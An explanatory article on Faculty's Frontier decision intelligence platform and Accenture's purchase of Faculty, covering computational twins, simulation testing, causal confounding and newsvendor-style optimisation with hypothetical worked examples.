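# Faculty Frontier, a decision intelligence platform, and its integration into Accenture

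## Decision intelligence, Faculty and Accenture

Faculty Frontier is business software that combines an organisation's data, predictive models and rules into a simulation of its workflows, then recommends decisions. Faculty, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company, launched it in May 2022. Accenture, a large consulting and technology services firm, bought Faculty in March 2026 and said it would add Frontier to its product suite. OpenAI's agent platform, also called Frontier, is unrelated.

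Faculty sells Frontier as a *decision intelligence* platform. Decision intelligence means software and methods that model a decision, predict the results of each option and recommend one. Most of the techniques are old; researchers were publishing mathematical rules for ordering stock in the early 1950s. The newer idea is to start from a specific decision and then assemble the data, forecasts and calculations relevant to it.

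### Four tasks, with a manufacturer's stock as the example

Faculty used a manufacturer to explain the product at its launch. Alsop (2022), in *Faculty launches “Frontier” to drive better organisational decision making*, reported the promise: the firm would know how much stock it needs to serve its customers, without tying up too much cash in inventory or holding old products when a new one is ready to ship. Suppose that this manufacturer makes water pumps, and that a manager decides each month how many finished pumps to order from the factory for the warehouse. (The figures below are hypothetical.)

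Describing what is happening mostly means counting, for example how many pumps are on the shelf, how many are on their way and how many were sold last month. *DeQL*, a specification for a database language (Brucato, Kholodkov and colleagues, 2026), calls such questions descriptive queries and notes that ordinary database software handles them well.

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen. For example, a forecasting model might predict that next month's demand is equally likely to be 60, 100 or 140 pumps, for an average of 100.

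Simulating means working out what would happen under a different choice. *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (Yang, Baxi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of stock that is simple enough to follow by hand. At the start of each period, any order due arrives. The firm then places a new order, which will arrive after a fixed number of periods. Customers come next, and any demand beyond the stock on hand is lost. The firm pays a holding cost on each leftover unit and a penalty on each lost sale. A computer runs this loop over many periods under one ordering rule, adds up the costs, and does the same for another rule. The pump manager can compare "order every month" with "order whenever stock falls below 80" without trying either on real customers. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how closely the loop resembles the actual business.

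Recommending a choice also requires options, constraints and a measurable objective, according to Brucato and colleagues. If an unsold pump costs £10 to store and a missed sale costs £30 in profit, ordering 100 pumps, the average of the forecast, costs about £533 a month on average, while ordering 140 costs £400. If the two costs are swapped, the best of the three orders drops to 60, even though the forecast is the same. If the warehouse has room for only 120 pumps, the best order under the original costs is 120, at about £467.

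A good forecast can still lead to a bad decision. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) showed this on a simulated shipping problem with five warehouses and twelve delivery locations. As the data grew, the cost of plans that treated the best-guess forecast as certain levelled off above the true optimum, because those plans ignored the uncertainty that remained after forecasting. The cost of plans that weighed the whole spread of past demand under similar conditions approached the optimum.

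### Dashboards, forecasts and chatbots

A dashboard describes the data, and a forecasting package adds predictions. With either one, the manager still has to keep the rest of the pump decision (the storage cost, the warehouse size, what a lost customer is worth) in their head or in a spreadsheet. A decision intelligence platform is supposed to include these factors explicitly and calculate with them.

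Chatbots are harder to separate from such platforms, and the usual argument that chatbots only produce text while platforms calculate has become less convincing. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) could support that argument. It gave a classic stock-ordering problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, three large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The models ordered too little of high-margin goods and too much of low-margin goods, a well-known human mistake. They also chased recent demand more than people do, and the errors persisted when the researchers supplied the correct formula.

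That no longer holds for the best models. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested newer models on operations research (OR), the mathematics of running operations efficiently. Each model got a single plain prompt per problem and a sandbox for running code. The test covered 34 published inventory problems, as well as problems in queueing and product selection. The strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best method in the source papers on almost every problem, even when it had to write one general algorithm before seeing the particular cases. The four models tested came out within eight months of one another, and the later ones were much better.

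Yang and colleagues had a language model invent ordering rules while a separate optimiser tuned the numbers in each rule. Over 30 stock problems, the combination cut costs by an average of 17.5% after one round and 30.0% after ten, compared with a tuned version of the standard rule of topping stock up to a fixed level. The language model on its own did substantially worse. This seems to contradict Baek's result, but the two are probably closer than they look, because Yang's default model was a DeepSeek release from March 2025, well behind the one Baek tested, and Baek's models could run their own numerical searches in the sandbox.

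A platform still differs from a chatbot in handling the work around the calculation. Baek deliberately left that work out of the prompts, which stated each problem in exact mathematical terms with every parameter known. A pump manufacturer's problem is less well defined, because delivery times vary, sales records omit customers who went elsewhere, and the finance and sales departments may disagree about what a missed sale costs. A platform is useful if it keeps live connections to the data, stores a goal and limits that people have agreed on, runs the same decision every month and records who approved what. A firm with capable engineers could probably build much of this around a general-purpose language model. Frontier has also become more like a chatbot, since its current version includes an AI agent, ADA, that answers questions in ordinary language.

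### Where the term comes from, and Gartner's category

O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a practitioners' handbook that Lorien Pratt co-wrote, dates the first use of "decision intelligence" in print to 1994 or earlier. The handbook's method dates from 2008, when Pratt and Mark Zangari, after hundreds of interviews with decision makers, published a white paper on what they first called decision engineering. Their central idea is that people can design a decision much as engineers design a bridge. A team first draws the actions open to it, the outcomes it wants, the chain of events in between and the outside factors it cannot control, and only then looks for data. For the pumps, the size of the order affects the stock on the shelf, which affects how many customers get their pump on time, which affects revenue. A supplier's delay is an outside factor.

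The handbook Pratt co-wrote also distinguishes two meanings of "decision". In machine learning, the word commonly refers to a conclusion, such as that a picture shows a cat or that there is a 20% chance of rain. In decision intelligence, it means choosing an action to get a result. The handbook deals mainly with choices that people make with help from machines, rather than fully automated ones such as Amazon's product recommendations.

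Software vendors have since adopted the name, and O'Reilly's handbook says they use it inconsistently. TechTarget's *What is decision intelligence?* draws a similar distinction. It says that Gartner, a research and advisory firm that rates business software, uses the term for documenting and engineering how people make decisions, while vendors usually mean tools that combine AI with business reporting and data science.

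Gartner's definition of the *software* is wide. On Gartner Peer Insights, its site for user reviews, a decision intelligence platform is software for building systems that support, augment or automate decisions, whether people or machines make them, by combining data, analytics, knowledge and AI. More telling are the requirements that Pidsley and Idoine (2026), in *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms*, set out in January 2026. A Magic Quadrant is Gartner's comparative rating of the vendors in a market, and this was the first for decision intelligence; according to Sapiens, one of the vendors, it covered 17 providers. Six features are mandatory:

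- modelling a decision explicitly, with its inputs, steps and outputs
- dividing the work between people and machines
- packaging decisions as reusable components
- running them
- monitoring them
- governing them, with logs and audits

Machine learning, optimisation and simulation are listed separately as common features. A product can therefore belong to the category without simulating or optimising anything, so a buyer who wants either capability has to check whether the product has it.

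Gartner's analysts also grade how much each product does without a person. They describe FICO's platform, which banks use, as acting without human review unless someone is needed, and Frontier as requiring explicit human approval before any action.

Gartner (2025) made a prediction that is cited constantly in this market: AI agents for decision intelligence would augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027. The forecast is loose. Gartner offered it as a planning assumption for organisations, did not estimate the total number of business decisions, and did not define "augmented", which could cover anything from an agent placing the pump order to a manager glancing at a suggested figure. Carlie Idoine, the Gartner analyst who presented it, warned that such agents "aren't a panacea, nor are they infallible". The Magic Quadrant includes the same forecast alongside a prediction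 that, by 2027, a quarter of ungoverned decisions that use large language models will cause financial or reputational loss.

Figures for current use are not much more reliable. Gartner's *Bridge AI and Business Outcomes With Decision Intelligence Trends* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of data and analytics chiefs in which one-third of organisations had implemented decision intelligence. The term can mean so many things that it is hard to know what these organisations had implemented.

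### Faculty and Accenture

Faculty was founded in 2014. It had just over 200 staff when it launched Frontier, and Accenture (2026) reported more than 400 when the purchase closed. Faculty mainly offers expert services rather than products. It advises clients on AI strategy and AI safety, and designs and builds custom AI systems. It built the Early Warning System that the National Health Service (NHS) used to forecast patient demand during the COVID-19 pandemic. Faculty (2025) says it works with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic on making their models safe.

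Frontier is the single product of Faculty, a company of consultants and engineers. At the launch, Faculty presented it as the result of years of laboratory research and hundreds of custom projects for clients. Its central component is a simulation of an organisation's work from end to end, which Faculty calls a computational twin.

Accenture had about 784,000 employees when it bought Faculty, so the people who joined from Faculty made up roughly one employee in two thousand. It reported about 814,000 employees at the end of August 2026, and annual revenue of $74.2 billion from more than 9,000 clients. Accenture brings Frontier relationships with these clients, who pay mainly for consulting and for managed services, in which Accenture runs part of a client's operations. Software is a growing sideline, and the business still depends mainly on people's work.

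The basic dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2022 | Faculty launches Frontier |
| 14 October 2025 | Faculty announces Frontier 3, the version with ADA |
| 6 January 2026 | Accenture announces that it will buy Faculty |
| 16 March 2026 | The purchase closes, on undisclosed terms |

### What kind of evidence exists

Most public information about Frontier comes from the companies that sell it. Faculty's web pages and press releases are the main source on the software's features, and they describe these reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to its results. The announcement of Frontier 3, for instance, gives no customer count or measured outcome. Press coverage adds little, because Alsop's report of the 2022 launch and the report of Frontier 3 by UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, both stay close to Faculty's wording. Accenture's press releases and earnings calls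 are better evidence of what Accenture intends to do with Frontier than of how well Frontier works.

The most substantial outside assessment is Gartner's, and it is mixed. Pidsley and Idoine classed Faculty as a "Visionary" and praised its pricing, its understanding of the market and its focus on life sciences. But they wrote that Frontier has "limited depth and quality of critical capabilities expected in this market" and that few of Faculty's own customers had adopted it. They also found the past year's releases of mandatory features underwhelming. On its page about the rating, Faculty calls the placing "an important recognition" and omits the criticisms. Gartner's assessment is an analyst's judgement of the product and vendor, and does not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

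Users have published little about Frontier. Gartner Peer Insights has five reviews of it, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. With so few reviews, changing one score from five stars to one would lower a simple average by 0.8. Gartner also warns readers not to take the reviews as statements of fact.

There is almost no independent testing. Baek published the code, the prompts and a full record of every run, so anyone can check how the language models did on those stock problems. A similar check on Frontier would be much harder, because the software works on clients' private data and a fair test has to establish what the client would have decided without it. Pidsley and Idoine reported that Faculty planned to introduce a "Return-on-Decision" framework in 2026 to automatically track the business impact of each decision made on Frontier. Its figures would be welcome, but they would still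 be the vendor's own measurements.

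## The computational twin: a simulation of how work flows

Frontier's computational twin simulates how a change in one part of an organisation affects the other parts. Feige (2022), then Faculty's director of AI, explained the motive two weeks before the launch in *Computational twins; the key to merging operational and strategic planning*. Feige argued that a decision can look best to the people who make it and still be poor for the organisation as a whole. For example, a sales team can run a successful promotion that brings in more orders than the warehouse can handle.

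### Events, elements and stages

The twin is built from event data. An event is a record that something happened at a certain time, such as a customer placing an order at 9:04, a picker taking the goods off the shelf at 14:30, or a van leaving with them at 17:00. Most organisations already hold records like these in their ordering, warehouse or hospital systems.

Faculty's product page *Computational Twin* describes a business process as a set of "elements", such as orders, patients or machine parts, that move through stages. Each element has its own details, such as an order's region, list of goods and promised delivery date.

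Predictive models then estimate when each element will leave its current stage and where it will go next. One model might use the number of items in an order to estimate how long the order will take to pick, and another might estimate the chance that the customer cancels while waiting. Faculty's *How our Computational Twin architecture could improve patient flow* (2022) describes a hospital version. A bed manager needs enough free beds for patients coming from accident and emergency (A&E), but keeping beds empty leaves fewer for patients having planned operations. The manager can test the effect of doing more planned surgery in the simulation before anyone changes the schedule.

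The simulation has to track which patients are using beds and which are waiting, because patients compete for the same beds. If one patient stays two days longer than expected, another may wait in A&E. A separate prediction for each patient would not capture this effect.

*The Computational Twin Engine*, a white paper by Faculty, explains how the simulation works. *Faculty AI*, a set of unsigned notes from November 2024, summarises the paper and lists six building blocks: elements, processes, stages, decisions, resources and metrics. In a warehouse, the orders would be elements, fulfilment the process, and waiting, picking and packing the stages. Which order to pick next would be a decision, the pickers a resource, and the average wait a metric. The notes also call the engine a discrete-event simulator. They are second-hand, but they fit Faculty's entry on G-Cloud, the UK government's marketplace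 for cloud services, which mentions arrivals, queues, staff and equipment.

Discrete-event simulation is a decades-old technique in which a program keeps a list of future events in order of time. It jumps to the earliest one, updates the state of the system, adds any new events that follow, and repeats. When an order arrives at 9:04 and a picker is free, the program might schedule "picking finished" for 9:19. If every picker is busy, the order joins a queue. Because the program skips the time between events, it can simulate months of work quickly. Many of the times are uncertain, so the program draws them at random from a plausible range and runs the whole simulation many times to produce a range of possible outcomes. Frontier can do many runs in parallel, and it saves snapshots of the simulated organisation along the way.

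Hospital planners use the same method without Frontier. *Using simulation for long-term bed modelling in critical care* combined it with long-term projections of demand at the University Hospital of Wales. The model suggested that the critical care unit would need at least 66 intensive care beds and 19 post-anaesthesia beds in 2040 for it to be full less than 5% of the time.

Faculty's *What is a computational twin?* (2023) dates similar models to the 1960s and says that early digital versions of organisations worked badly because a small number of hand-written rules could not capture a complicated business. Faculty's solution is to learn the rules from data with machine learning. This is a reasonable improvement for estimating picking times and lengths of stay, where there are thousands of past cases.

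A simulation needs a list of the workflow's stages, which process mining can produce automatically from a log of events. The software groups the events by order number, sorts each group by time and draws the routes that orders took, including unplanned ones such as a return trip for repacking. An article promoting the simulation vendor Simul8, published by INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, presents process mining as a natural partner for simulation. Frontier's event data would suit the technique, but any closer link is an inference. Faculty's G-Cloud entry instead describes a discovery phase in which people work out the client's decision workflows before building a twin, and Faculty's *Developer Studio* describes tools that engineers use to define and edit the twin's structure. People therefore seem to map much of the workflow themselves, and the simulation will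 lack any step they overlook.

### A promotion at a warehouse

Suppose that a warehouse receives 100 orders a day and can pick 110. A promotion then raises orders to 130 a day for ten days. (These figures, like those for the pump manufacturer, are hypothetical.)

| End of day | Orders that day | Picked that day | Backlog | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 0.2 days |
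| 5 | 130 | 110 | 100 | 0.9 days |
| 10 | 130 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 days |
| 20 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0.9 days |
| 30 | 100 | 110 | 0 | none |

The backlog grows by 20 orders a day and reaches 200. The warehouse handles 110 orders a day, so a customer who orders at that point waits about 1.8 days. When the promotion ends, the warehouse has room for only 10 extra orders a day, so it needs another 20 days to catch up. A sales forecast could correctly predict the ten busy days without showing the warehouse manager that orders would still be delayed for 20 days afterward.

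The manager can now compare responses. Suppose there is money for ten days of overtime, which would let the warehouse pick 120 orders a day. Overtime during the promotion keeps the peak backlog to 100 orders, while overtime right after it lets the backlog reach 200. In both cases the backlog clears on day 20 and the overtime bill is the same, but the early overtime halves the total waiting, from 2,000 order-days to 1,000 (one order-day is one order waiting for one day).

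A spreadsheet can do all of this. Simulation becomes useful when averages are misleading. Suppose daily orders are equally likely to be 80 or 120, and the warehouse can still pick 110. Even without a promotion, about 12 orders would be left over at the end of each day on average, because the warehouse cannot use spare capacity on a quiet day to pick orders that have not yet arrived. A calculation using the average, which is still 100 orders a day, would show no backlog.

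Following individual orders also lets the model treat them differently. Next-day orders can jump the queue, which lengthens the wait for other orders. Large orders can take longer to pick. Some customers will cancel after a day of waiting, which shortens the queue but loses sales. A model that tracks only the total number of orders would need a separate correction for each of these effects.

### Regional and national forecasts

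Large organisations often forecast the same thing several times. Suppose the warehouse serves a northern region and a southern one. During the promotion, the northern sales team's model predicts 75 orders a day and the southern team's model predicts 55, for a total of 130. Head office's own model, fitted to national sales, predicts 120. The regions book enough vans for 130 orders a day, while head office hires enough pickers for 120. With a picking capacity of 110, head office expects a backlog of 100 orders after ten days, but the regional forecasts imply 200.

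None of the three teams necessarily made a mistake, since their models learned from different data. Statisticians can adjust the separate forecasts until they add up, using methods known as forecast reconciliation. They might raise the national figure to 126 and lower the regional ones to match, giving more weight to the forecasts that have been more reliable.

The twin avoids the contradiction earlier. Every simulated order belongs to a region, and the software counts the northern orders to get the northern forecast and all the orders to get the national one, so the two cannot disagree. Faculty describes this as deriving aggregate outcomes from the elements, with every output tied to the same underlying state. Forecasters would call this a bottom-up approach, although the match with their methods is an inference from Faculty's description. The software can also use the same orders to calculate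 the picking workload, the number of vans and the revenue, so departments that plan different things start from the same simulated orders.

The simulation also helps planners deal with uncertainty. Suppose a company has two regions, and each has a one-in-ten chance of receiving more orders than its "busy day" number. National orders will usually exceed the sum of those two numbers less than one day in ten, because the regions are not always busy together. A planner who staffed for the sum would probably hire too many people. With a simulation, the planner can see how often the national total passes a given level across many runs. This works only if the model correctly links demand in the two regions, since a national promotion makes both busy at once.

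Agreement between forecasts does not make them accurate. If the model of individual orders generates 10% too few orders in each region, the regional and national totals will all be 10% too low. Data on small groups are also noisy, so a forecast made directly from national sales can be more accurate than one built up from single orders. When separate forecasts give 120 and 130, managers can see that at least one model is wrong, but a shared simulation removes that warning. A firm that adopts a twin would do well to keep a simple national forecast as a check.

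### Computational twins and digital twins

Faculty says a computational twin represents a whole process, such as a supply chain, along with the decisions people make in it. It calls this "fundamentally different" from the more familiar digital twin, which represents an object or a single system. Feige's example of a digital twin was a train, and Faculty's *AI simulation* (2024) uses a Formula 1 car.

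The history of the term "digital twin" gives Faculty some support. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (2026) traces the first definition to a 2010 NASA roadmap, which described a highly realistic simulation of a particular vehicle, using data from its sensors and maintenance history. The paper's own example is a predictive model that uses live data from a jet engine in service to estimate the engine's remaining useful life. The Alan Turing Institute's *Towards ecosystems of connected digital twins to address global challenges* also defines a digital twin as a representation of a physical entity, but adds that such twins give insight into processes as well as structures and products.

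But the term "digital twin" is now mostly used more broadly. *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* defines a digital twin as a representation of a "natural, engineered, or social system", which would include a warehouse and its staff. NHS England's *SynPath Decisions* describes a digital twin of a healthcare system, with the population's needs as the input, the supply of care as the constraint, and activity and waiting times as the output. This is very close to what Faculty calls a computational twin. Fujitsu (2026) sells digital twin consultancy on the same government marketplace as Faculty, and starts by assessing a client's operational processes.

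Faculty's staff have not distinguished between the terms either. Heritage, a business development manager in Faculty's defence arm, described the company's work for a health service trust as a "computational Digital Twin" in *Introduce Yourself*, a post on an online forum for digital twin practitioners. Faculty also included Frontier in its entry in that site's register of digital twin suppliers. Yet in January 2026, Faculty's *G-Cloud 15 Applied AI Lot 2b* (2026) listed digital twins and computational twins as separate services.

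A more useful test is whether information flows both ways. A study by the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, treats two-way interaction between the real and virtual systems as central to a digital twin (reported in UT Austin, 2024). The real system updates the model, and the model's results lead to changes in the real system. Frontier can meet this test when it receives live data and a manager acts on its output. If a planning team loads last quarter's data once and explores scenarios, it is running an ordinary simulation, even if the vendor calls it a digital twin.

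Faculty is right that the two kinds of twin differ in subject matter, but a computational twin is best understood as a digital twin of a business process. The difference affects how far to trust a computational twin. Engineers modelling an engine can rely on the laws of physics, which don't change, whereas a warehouse model depends on the behaviour of customers and workers, which may change when prices, managers or rules do.

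Doubts about digital twins in general also apply to the product under its new name. Karen Willcox, who chaired the National Academies study, and Segundo wrote in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that the publicity for digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success.

### The 98% claim

On its 2023 page about computational twins, Faculty promised "true scenario planning with predictive accuracy of around 98%". It did not state what it had predicted, how far ahead, for which client or compared with what, so the figure has almost no meaning.

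The warehouse example shows why. Suppose somebody forecasts 100 orders for every day of the year. On the 355 ordinary days, the forecast misses by 1.5% on average. On the ten days of the promotion, the only event the manager needed to plan for, customers place 130 orders a day and the forecast misses by 23%. Its average accuracy over the year is still about 98%.

The choice of quantity matters just as much, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. A firm's yearly demand is therefore much easier to predict than the day a given order will leave. The word "scenario" makes the claim harder still to interpret, because measuring a scenario's accuracy requires someone to make the change and see what happens, and most scenarios are choices that managers considered and rejected.

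Faculty had published more informative figures a year earlier in *Frontier Discharge Management* (2022), a slide deck about a Frontier module for Hywel Dda University Health Board, which runs hospitals in west Wales. The module predicted at admission how long a patient would stay. Faculty reported that it correctly classified 73% of the patients who stayed 21 days or more, and gave an accurate length of stay for 80% of inpatients. For the long-stay patients, its accuracy was 10% better than a baseline that used the median stay for the ward that admitted them.

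These numbers are lower than 98% but much more useful, because a reader can tell what the module predicted, when, and what it had to beat. However, Faculty did not say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate, or how many short-stay patients the module wrongly flagged as long-stay, which matters to a discharge team with limited time. The deck also gives projected savings for the board of 3,000 bed days and £1.4 million a year.

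### How to test a simulation

The standard check is back-testing. The tester picks a date in the past, gives the simulation only what the organisation knew on that date, runs it forward and compares the result with what happened. One date proves little, so the tester repeats this for many dates, including some unusual ones.

A back-test can easily use information by accident that nobody had at the time. If a predictive model trained on data from all of last year, that data included the June promotion, so a back-test that starts in May will overstate the model's accuracy. Staff often correct records later, which causes the same problem. If a hospital's database now shows a patient's true discharge date, the tester has to replace it with whatever estimate the ward had at the time.

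The next step is to compare the simulation with a simple, free forecast, such as "the same as this day last week". If the twin misses daily orders by 6 on average and the simple forecast misses by 8, the twin has cut the error by a quarter, but if the simple forecast misses by only 5, the twin is less accurate than the free alternative. The tester should also check that the real figure falls inside the twin's 90% ranges about nine times in ten. The comparison should cover waits and queues as well as totals, because a model can get the number of dispatched orders right while getting the backlog badly wrong.

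Frontier appears to have the parts that such tests need. Faculty's *Simulation Engine* describes "historical playback", which streams past events through the twin to recreate earlier states of the organisation, and forecasts with confidence intervals. On Faculty's product page, *Frontier*, Huw Thomas, finance director at Hywel Dda, praises being able to "fast forward and rewind". More recently, Faculty (2026) announced developer tools for life sciences customers for checking a twin against real-world data, with AI agents that look for the cause of any mismatch. Faculty acknowledges in its G-Cloud entry that the first deployment involves validating the models with the client, and that the models may need more work as conditions change.

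The published evidence does not include a back-test of a whole twin that compares its errors with those of a simple forecast. Such a test is informative only if the simulation has to predict events it has not been given. Replaying history is not enough, because a recording of the past will match the past perfectly.

### Choices that nobody has tried

Even an excellent back-test covers only the conditions and decisions that the organisation has experienced, and managers usually want a simulation so that they can try others.

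Suppose the warehouse has two possible models. In model A, the pickers can always handle up to 110 orders a day. In model B, they slow down to 100 a day once the backlog reaches 100, because trolleys block the aisles. On ordinary days there is hardly any backlog, so the two models make identical predictions. A back-test over a year of ordinary days would give them the same excellent score, and adding more ordinary days wouldn't help the manager determine which is right. For the promotion, model A predicts that the backlog will peak at 200 and clear by day 30. Model B predicts that it will reach 250 and never clear, because 100 orders arrive each day and the pickers handle exactly 100.

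The records can also understate demand. During the promotion the warehouse ships 110 orders a day, although customers place 130. A model that estimates demand from shipments will never put it above 110, so it will show no benefit from hiring more pickers. NHS England's design for its healthcare twin addresses this problem by using scenarios that change the population's needs, the way the system works or the supply of care, and having the model calculate the resulting activity. Frontier's elements and resources make the same separation of inputs from activity possible, but the people who build each twin have to do this correctly. They also need a model of cause and effect, which the twin includes alongside its decision rules.

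Hardwick (2026), in *Agents are automating the ‘white box’ world of decision-making*, makes the best argument for using simulation in these cases anyway. Hardwick, who helped to design and write Frontier's twin engine, accepts that the most important decisions are often rare and new, with little good data behind them. A purely data-driven model has little to learn from in such cases, but a simulation can also include facts that experts already know, such as the minimum time a regulator takes to review an application. Experts can also trace how the simulation reached a result and object to a particular step.

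This is a good reason to prefer a simulation to a black box when data are scarce, but it doesn't justify trusting the simulation's numbers. Expert knowledge varies in quality. A warehouse certainly cannot ship an order before picking it, but a manager's belief that the pickers can keep up 110 a day under pressure is a guess. Both go into the model in the same way, and its explanation will be equally clear whether the guess is right or wrong. Faculty's 2023 page exaggerates when it says that computational twins remove the need to rely solely on the past. The machine-learning models inside them still learn from past data, and the rest comes from people's assumptions.

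The manager can reduce the doubt by simulating the promotion in both models and checking whether the best choice changes. If early overtime comes out ahead in each, the disagreement about blocked aisles matters less. Past disruptions, such as a strike or an earlier sale, make much better test cases than ordinary weeks. The most convincing check is a small trial. The firm could write down the twin's forecast, run the promotion in one region for a few days, and compare the backlog with the forecast before extending the promotion to the rest of the country.

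## From prediction to recommendation: causes, goals and limits

Recommending an option takes more than simulating the result of each one. Faculty's product page *Modelling Business Reality* lists two features of the twin that are meant to turn predictions into recommendations: it encodes the causal links between actions and outcomes, and it includes "prescriptive" models, which choose the actions that best serve a business goal. Both features can fail even when the forecasts are good.

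### A discount that seems to lose sales

An intervention is a change somebody makes, such as cutting a price. Predicting the effect of a price cut is harder than predicting what usually happens when a price is low, because managers don't cut prices at random.

Suppose a shop has quiet weeks, with 80 sales, and busy weeks, with 120. A discount adds 10 sales in either kind of week. The manager uses it mostly to liven up quiet weeks, and after 20 weeks the (hypothetical) records look like this:

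| Type of week | Weeks with discount | Sales per week | Weeks without | Sales per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 | 90 | 2 | 80 |
| Busy | 2 | 130 | 8 | 120 |
| All weeks | 10 | 98 on average | 10 | 112 on average |

The discount adds 10 sales a week, but the raw averages make it seem to lose 14. The type of week is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both the action and the outcome. Busy weeks bring 40 more sales than quiet ones, and they make up 80% of the weeks without a discount but only 20% of the weeks with one. That difference alone gives the full-price weeks an average lead of 24 sales, which hides the discount's effect.

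The manager can correct for this by comparing quiet weeks only with other quiet weeks, and busy weeks only with other busy weeks. In both cases, weeks with the discount average 10 more sales than weeks without it. To get an overall figure, the manager weights each type of week by how common it is, which here is half and half. The shop would average (90 + 130) / 2 = 110 sales if it always ran the discount, and (80 + 120) / 2 = 100 if it never did.

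A forecasting model could learn the misleading pattern and still forecast well, because a discount is a sign of a week with fewer sales as long as the manager keeps the same habits. The pattern becomes a problem when someone uses the model to decide whether to run the discount. *Introduction to causal inference and RCT playbook*, a paper for actuaries, gives confounding as a reason predictive accuracy alone is often not enough for making decisions.

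Faculty has also warned its customers against mistaking correlation for causation. Faculty's *Correlation is bad for business. Causal models could be the answer*, from June 2022, uses the example of sunscreen sales and shark attacks, which rise together because hot weather sends people to the beach. Faculty wrote there that causal models are "at the heart of" Frontier but did not explain how they separate causes from coincidences.

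### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Some of this causal knowledge is built into the simulation. If the manager of a simulated warehouse adds a picker, the queue gets shorter because orders need pickers, and nobody has to study past hiring to find that out. But the logic of queues doesn't determine how many more people will order at a lower price, so someone has to estimate that, usually from records like the shop's. A twin could therefore be right about cause and effect in the warehouse but still be wrong about how customers respond to a discount.

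*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) divides the work into finding out what affects what, measuring the size of each effect, and using the results to choose actions. The review says that most existing methods assume detailed prior knowledge or a strong causal model. On its product page, Faculty says that the twin "codifies" causal systems, which suggests that people write down at least part of the causal model, while its 2022 article describes models that learn causal relationships. The causal model matters because adjusting for the wrong thing can also mislead. If a discount works by bringing more people into the shop, an analyst who compares only weeks with the same number of visitors will remove the effect they wanted to measure.

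The review notes that non-causal analysis may be enough when it is easy to determine what the alternatives would have produced. The pump manufacturer's monthly order is close to such a case. Unlike a discount, the size of the order hardly changes how many customers want a pump, so once the manager knows the demand, simple arithmetic gives the cost of every order they could have placed.

### When only an experiment will do

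The adjustment worked for the shop because the records showed the type of week and the manager had tried both prices in each type of week. It fails if either condition is missing.

Suppose the manager skipped the discount in two quiet weeks because a rival shop had closed for repairs, and the closure brought in 10 extra customers a week. The shop would then have recorded 90 sales in every quiet week, with or without the discount. If nobody recorded the closure, even a careful comparison would suggest that the discount does nothing in quiet weeks. Or suppose the manager had discounted every quiet week and no busy ones. The records would then contain no quiet week at full price, so nobody could tell from them whether the discount adds 10 sales or loses 10.

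More data of the same kind doesn't remove confounding error. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) studied how to set prices from past sales and found that, in general, the size of this error can't be estimated from the data. It also found that a purely predictive method can still get reasonably close to the best profit under certain assumptions about how prices and demand behave. But a manager has to justify those assumptions from knowledge of the business.

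An experiment avoids the problem because the shop picks the discount weeks at random instead of leaving the choice to the manager. If it picks ten of the next 20 weeks, the rival's repairs are as likely to fall in a discount week as in any other. A small experiment can still be noisy, because the draw might put most of the busy weeks in one group. With ten quiet and ten busy weeks, errors of about nine sales would be typical, nearly as large as the effect. The shop can do better by randomly picking five quiet weeks and five busy weeks for the discount. The averages would then be 110 and 100, apart from other noise.

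Faculty's *A/B testing* (2020) describes a test for a marketing client in which website customers were randomly assigned to see either a 15% discount code or nothing after a purchase. According to the article, only random groups allow any conclusion about causes.

Such tests are harder to run in operations. If half of a warehouse's customers get a discount and order more, the other half may wait longer for the same pickers, so the comparison no longer shows what would happen if everyone got the discount. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics for work on causality, told Stanford's business school that many problems "call for more complex experiments". The warehouse could, for example, offer the discount to whole regions or for whole weeks at a time.

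### Turning a goal into a calculation

Stating a decision's objective, options and constraints, as for the pump order, turns it into an *optimisation problem*. In the classic *newsvendor problem*, a seller must choose how much stock to order before knowing the demand, as a newsvendor does each morning. The objective is to minimise the expected cost.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200. Ordering one unit too few costs £30 in lost profit, and ordering one too many costs £10. Operations researchers write these costs as c_u and c_o.

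Lecture notes from Seoul National University derive the answer by looking at the last unit ordered. That unit saves £30 if demand is high enough to use it and wastes £10 if not. Early units are almost certain to sell, so they are worth ordering. Each further unit is less likely to sell, and the seller should stop when the expected gain equals the expected loss. This happens when the probability that the stock covers all the demand reaches

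c_u / (c_u + c_o) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75.

On this bell curve, demand has a 75% chance of staying below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 1,000 + 0.674 × 200, or about 1,135 units. Its expected cost is about £2,540, compared with £3,190 for an order of 1,000, the average forecast. By the same rule, the pump manager, who faces the same two costs, should order 140 pumps because an order of 100 covers demand only two times in three, which is less than 75%.

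As with the pumps, the best order changes with the costs. It rises to about 1,256 units if a missed sale costs £90, and falls to 1,000 if it costs £10.

The same calculation also gives the value of relaxing a constraint. If the warehouse holds only 1,100 units, the seller should fill it, and room for one more unit would be worth about £2.34. A manager can compare that figure with the rent on extra space.

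No such formula exists for a whole warehouse with queues, cancellations and several products. An optimiser can instead search by proposing a plan, simulating it, scoring the result and trying another. Faculty's *Real-World Decision Testing* says Frontier uses its simulation to identify the best decisions, but does not name the search method.

The search must also be restricted to inputs the business can control. An optimiser that could alter any input would set demand high and make suppliers punctual. According to Faculty's marketplace entry, Frontier's interface for business users separates controllable actions from uncontrollable assumptions, but the programming interface, through which other software runs the twin, treats both as generic "levers". Engineers who build their own optimiser on top of it have to maintain the distinction themselves.

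### Badly chosen targets

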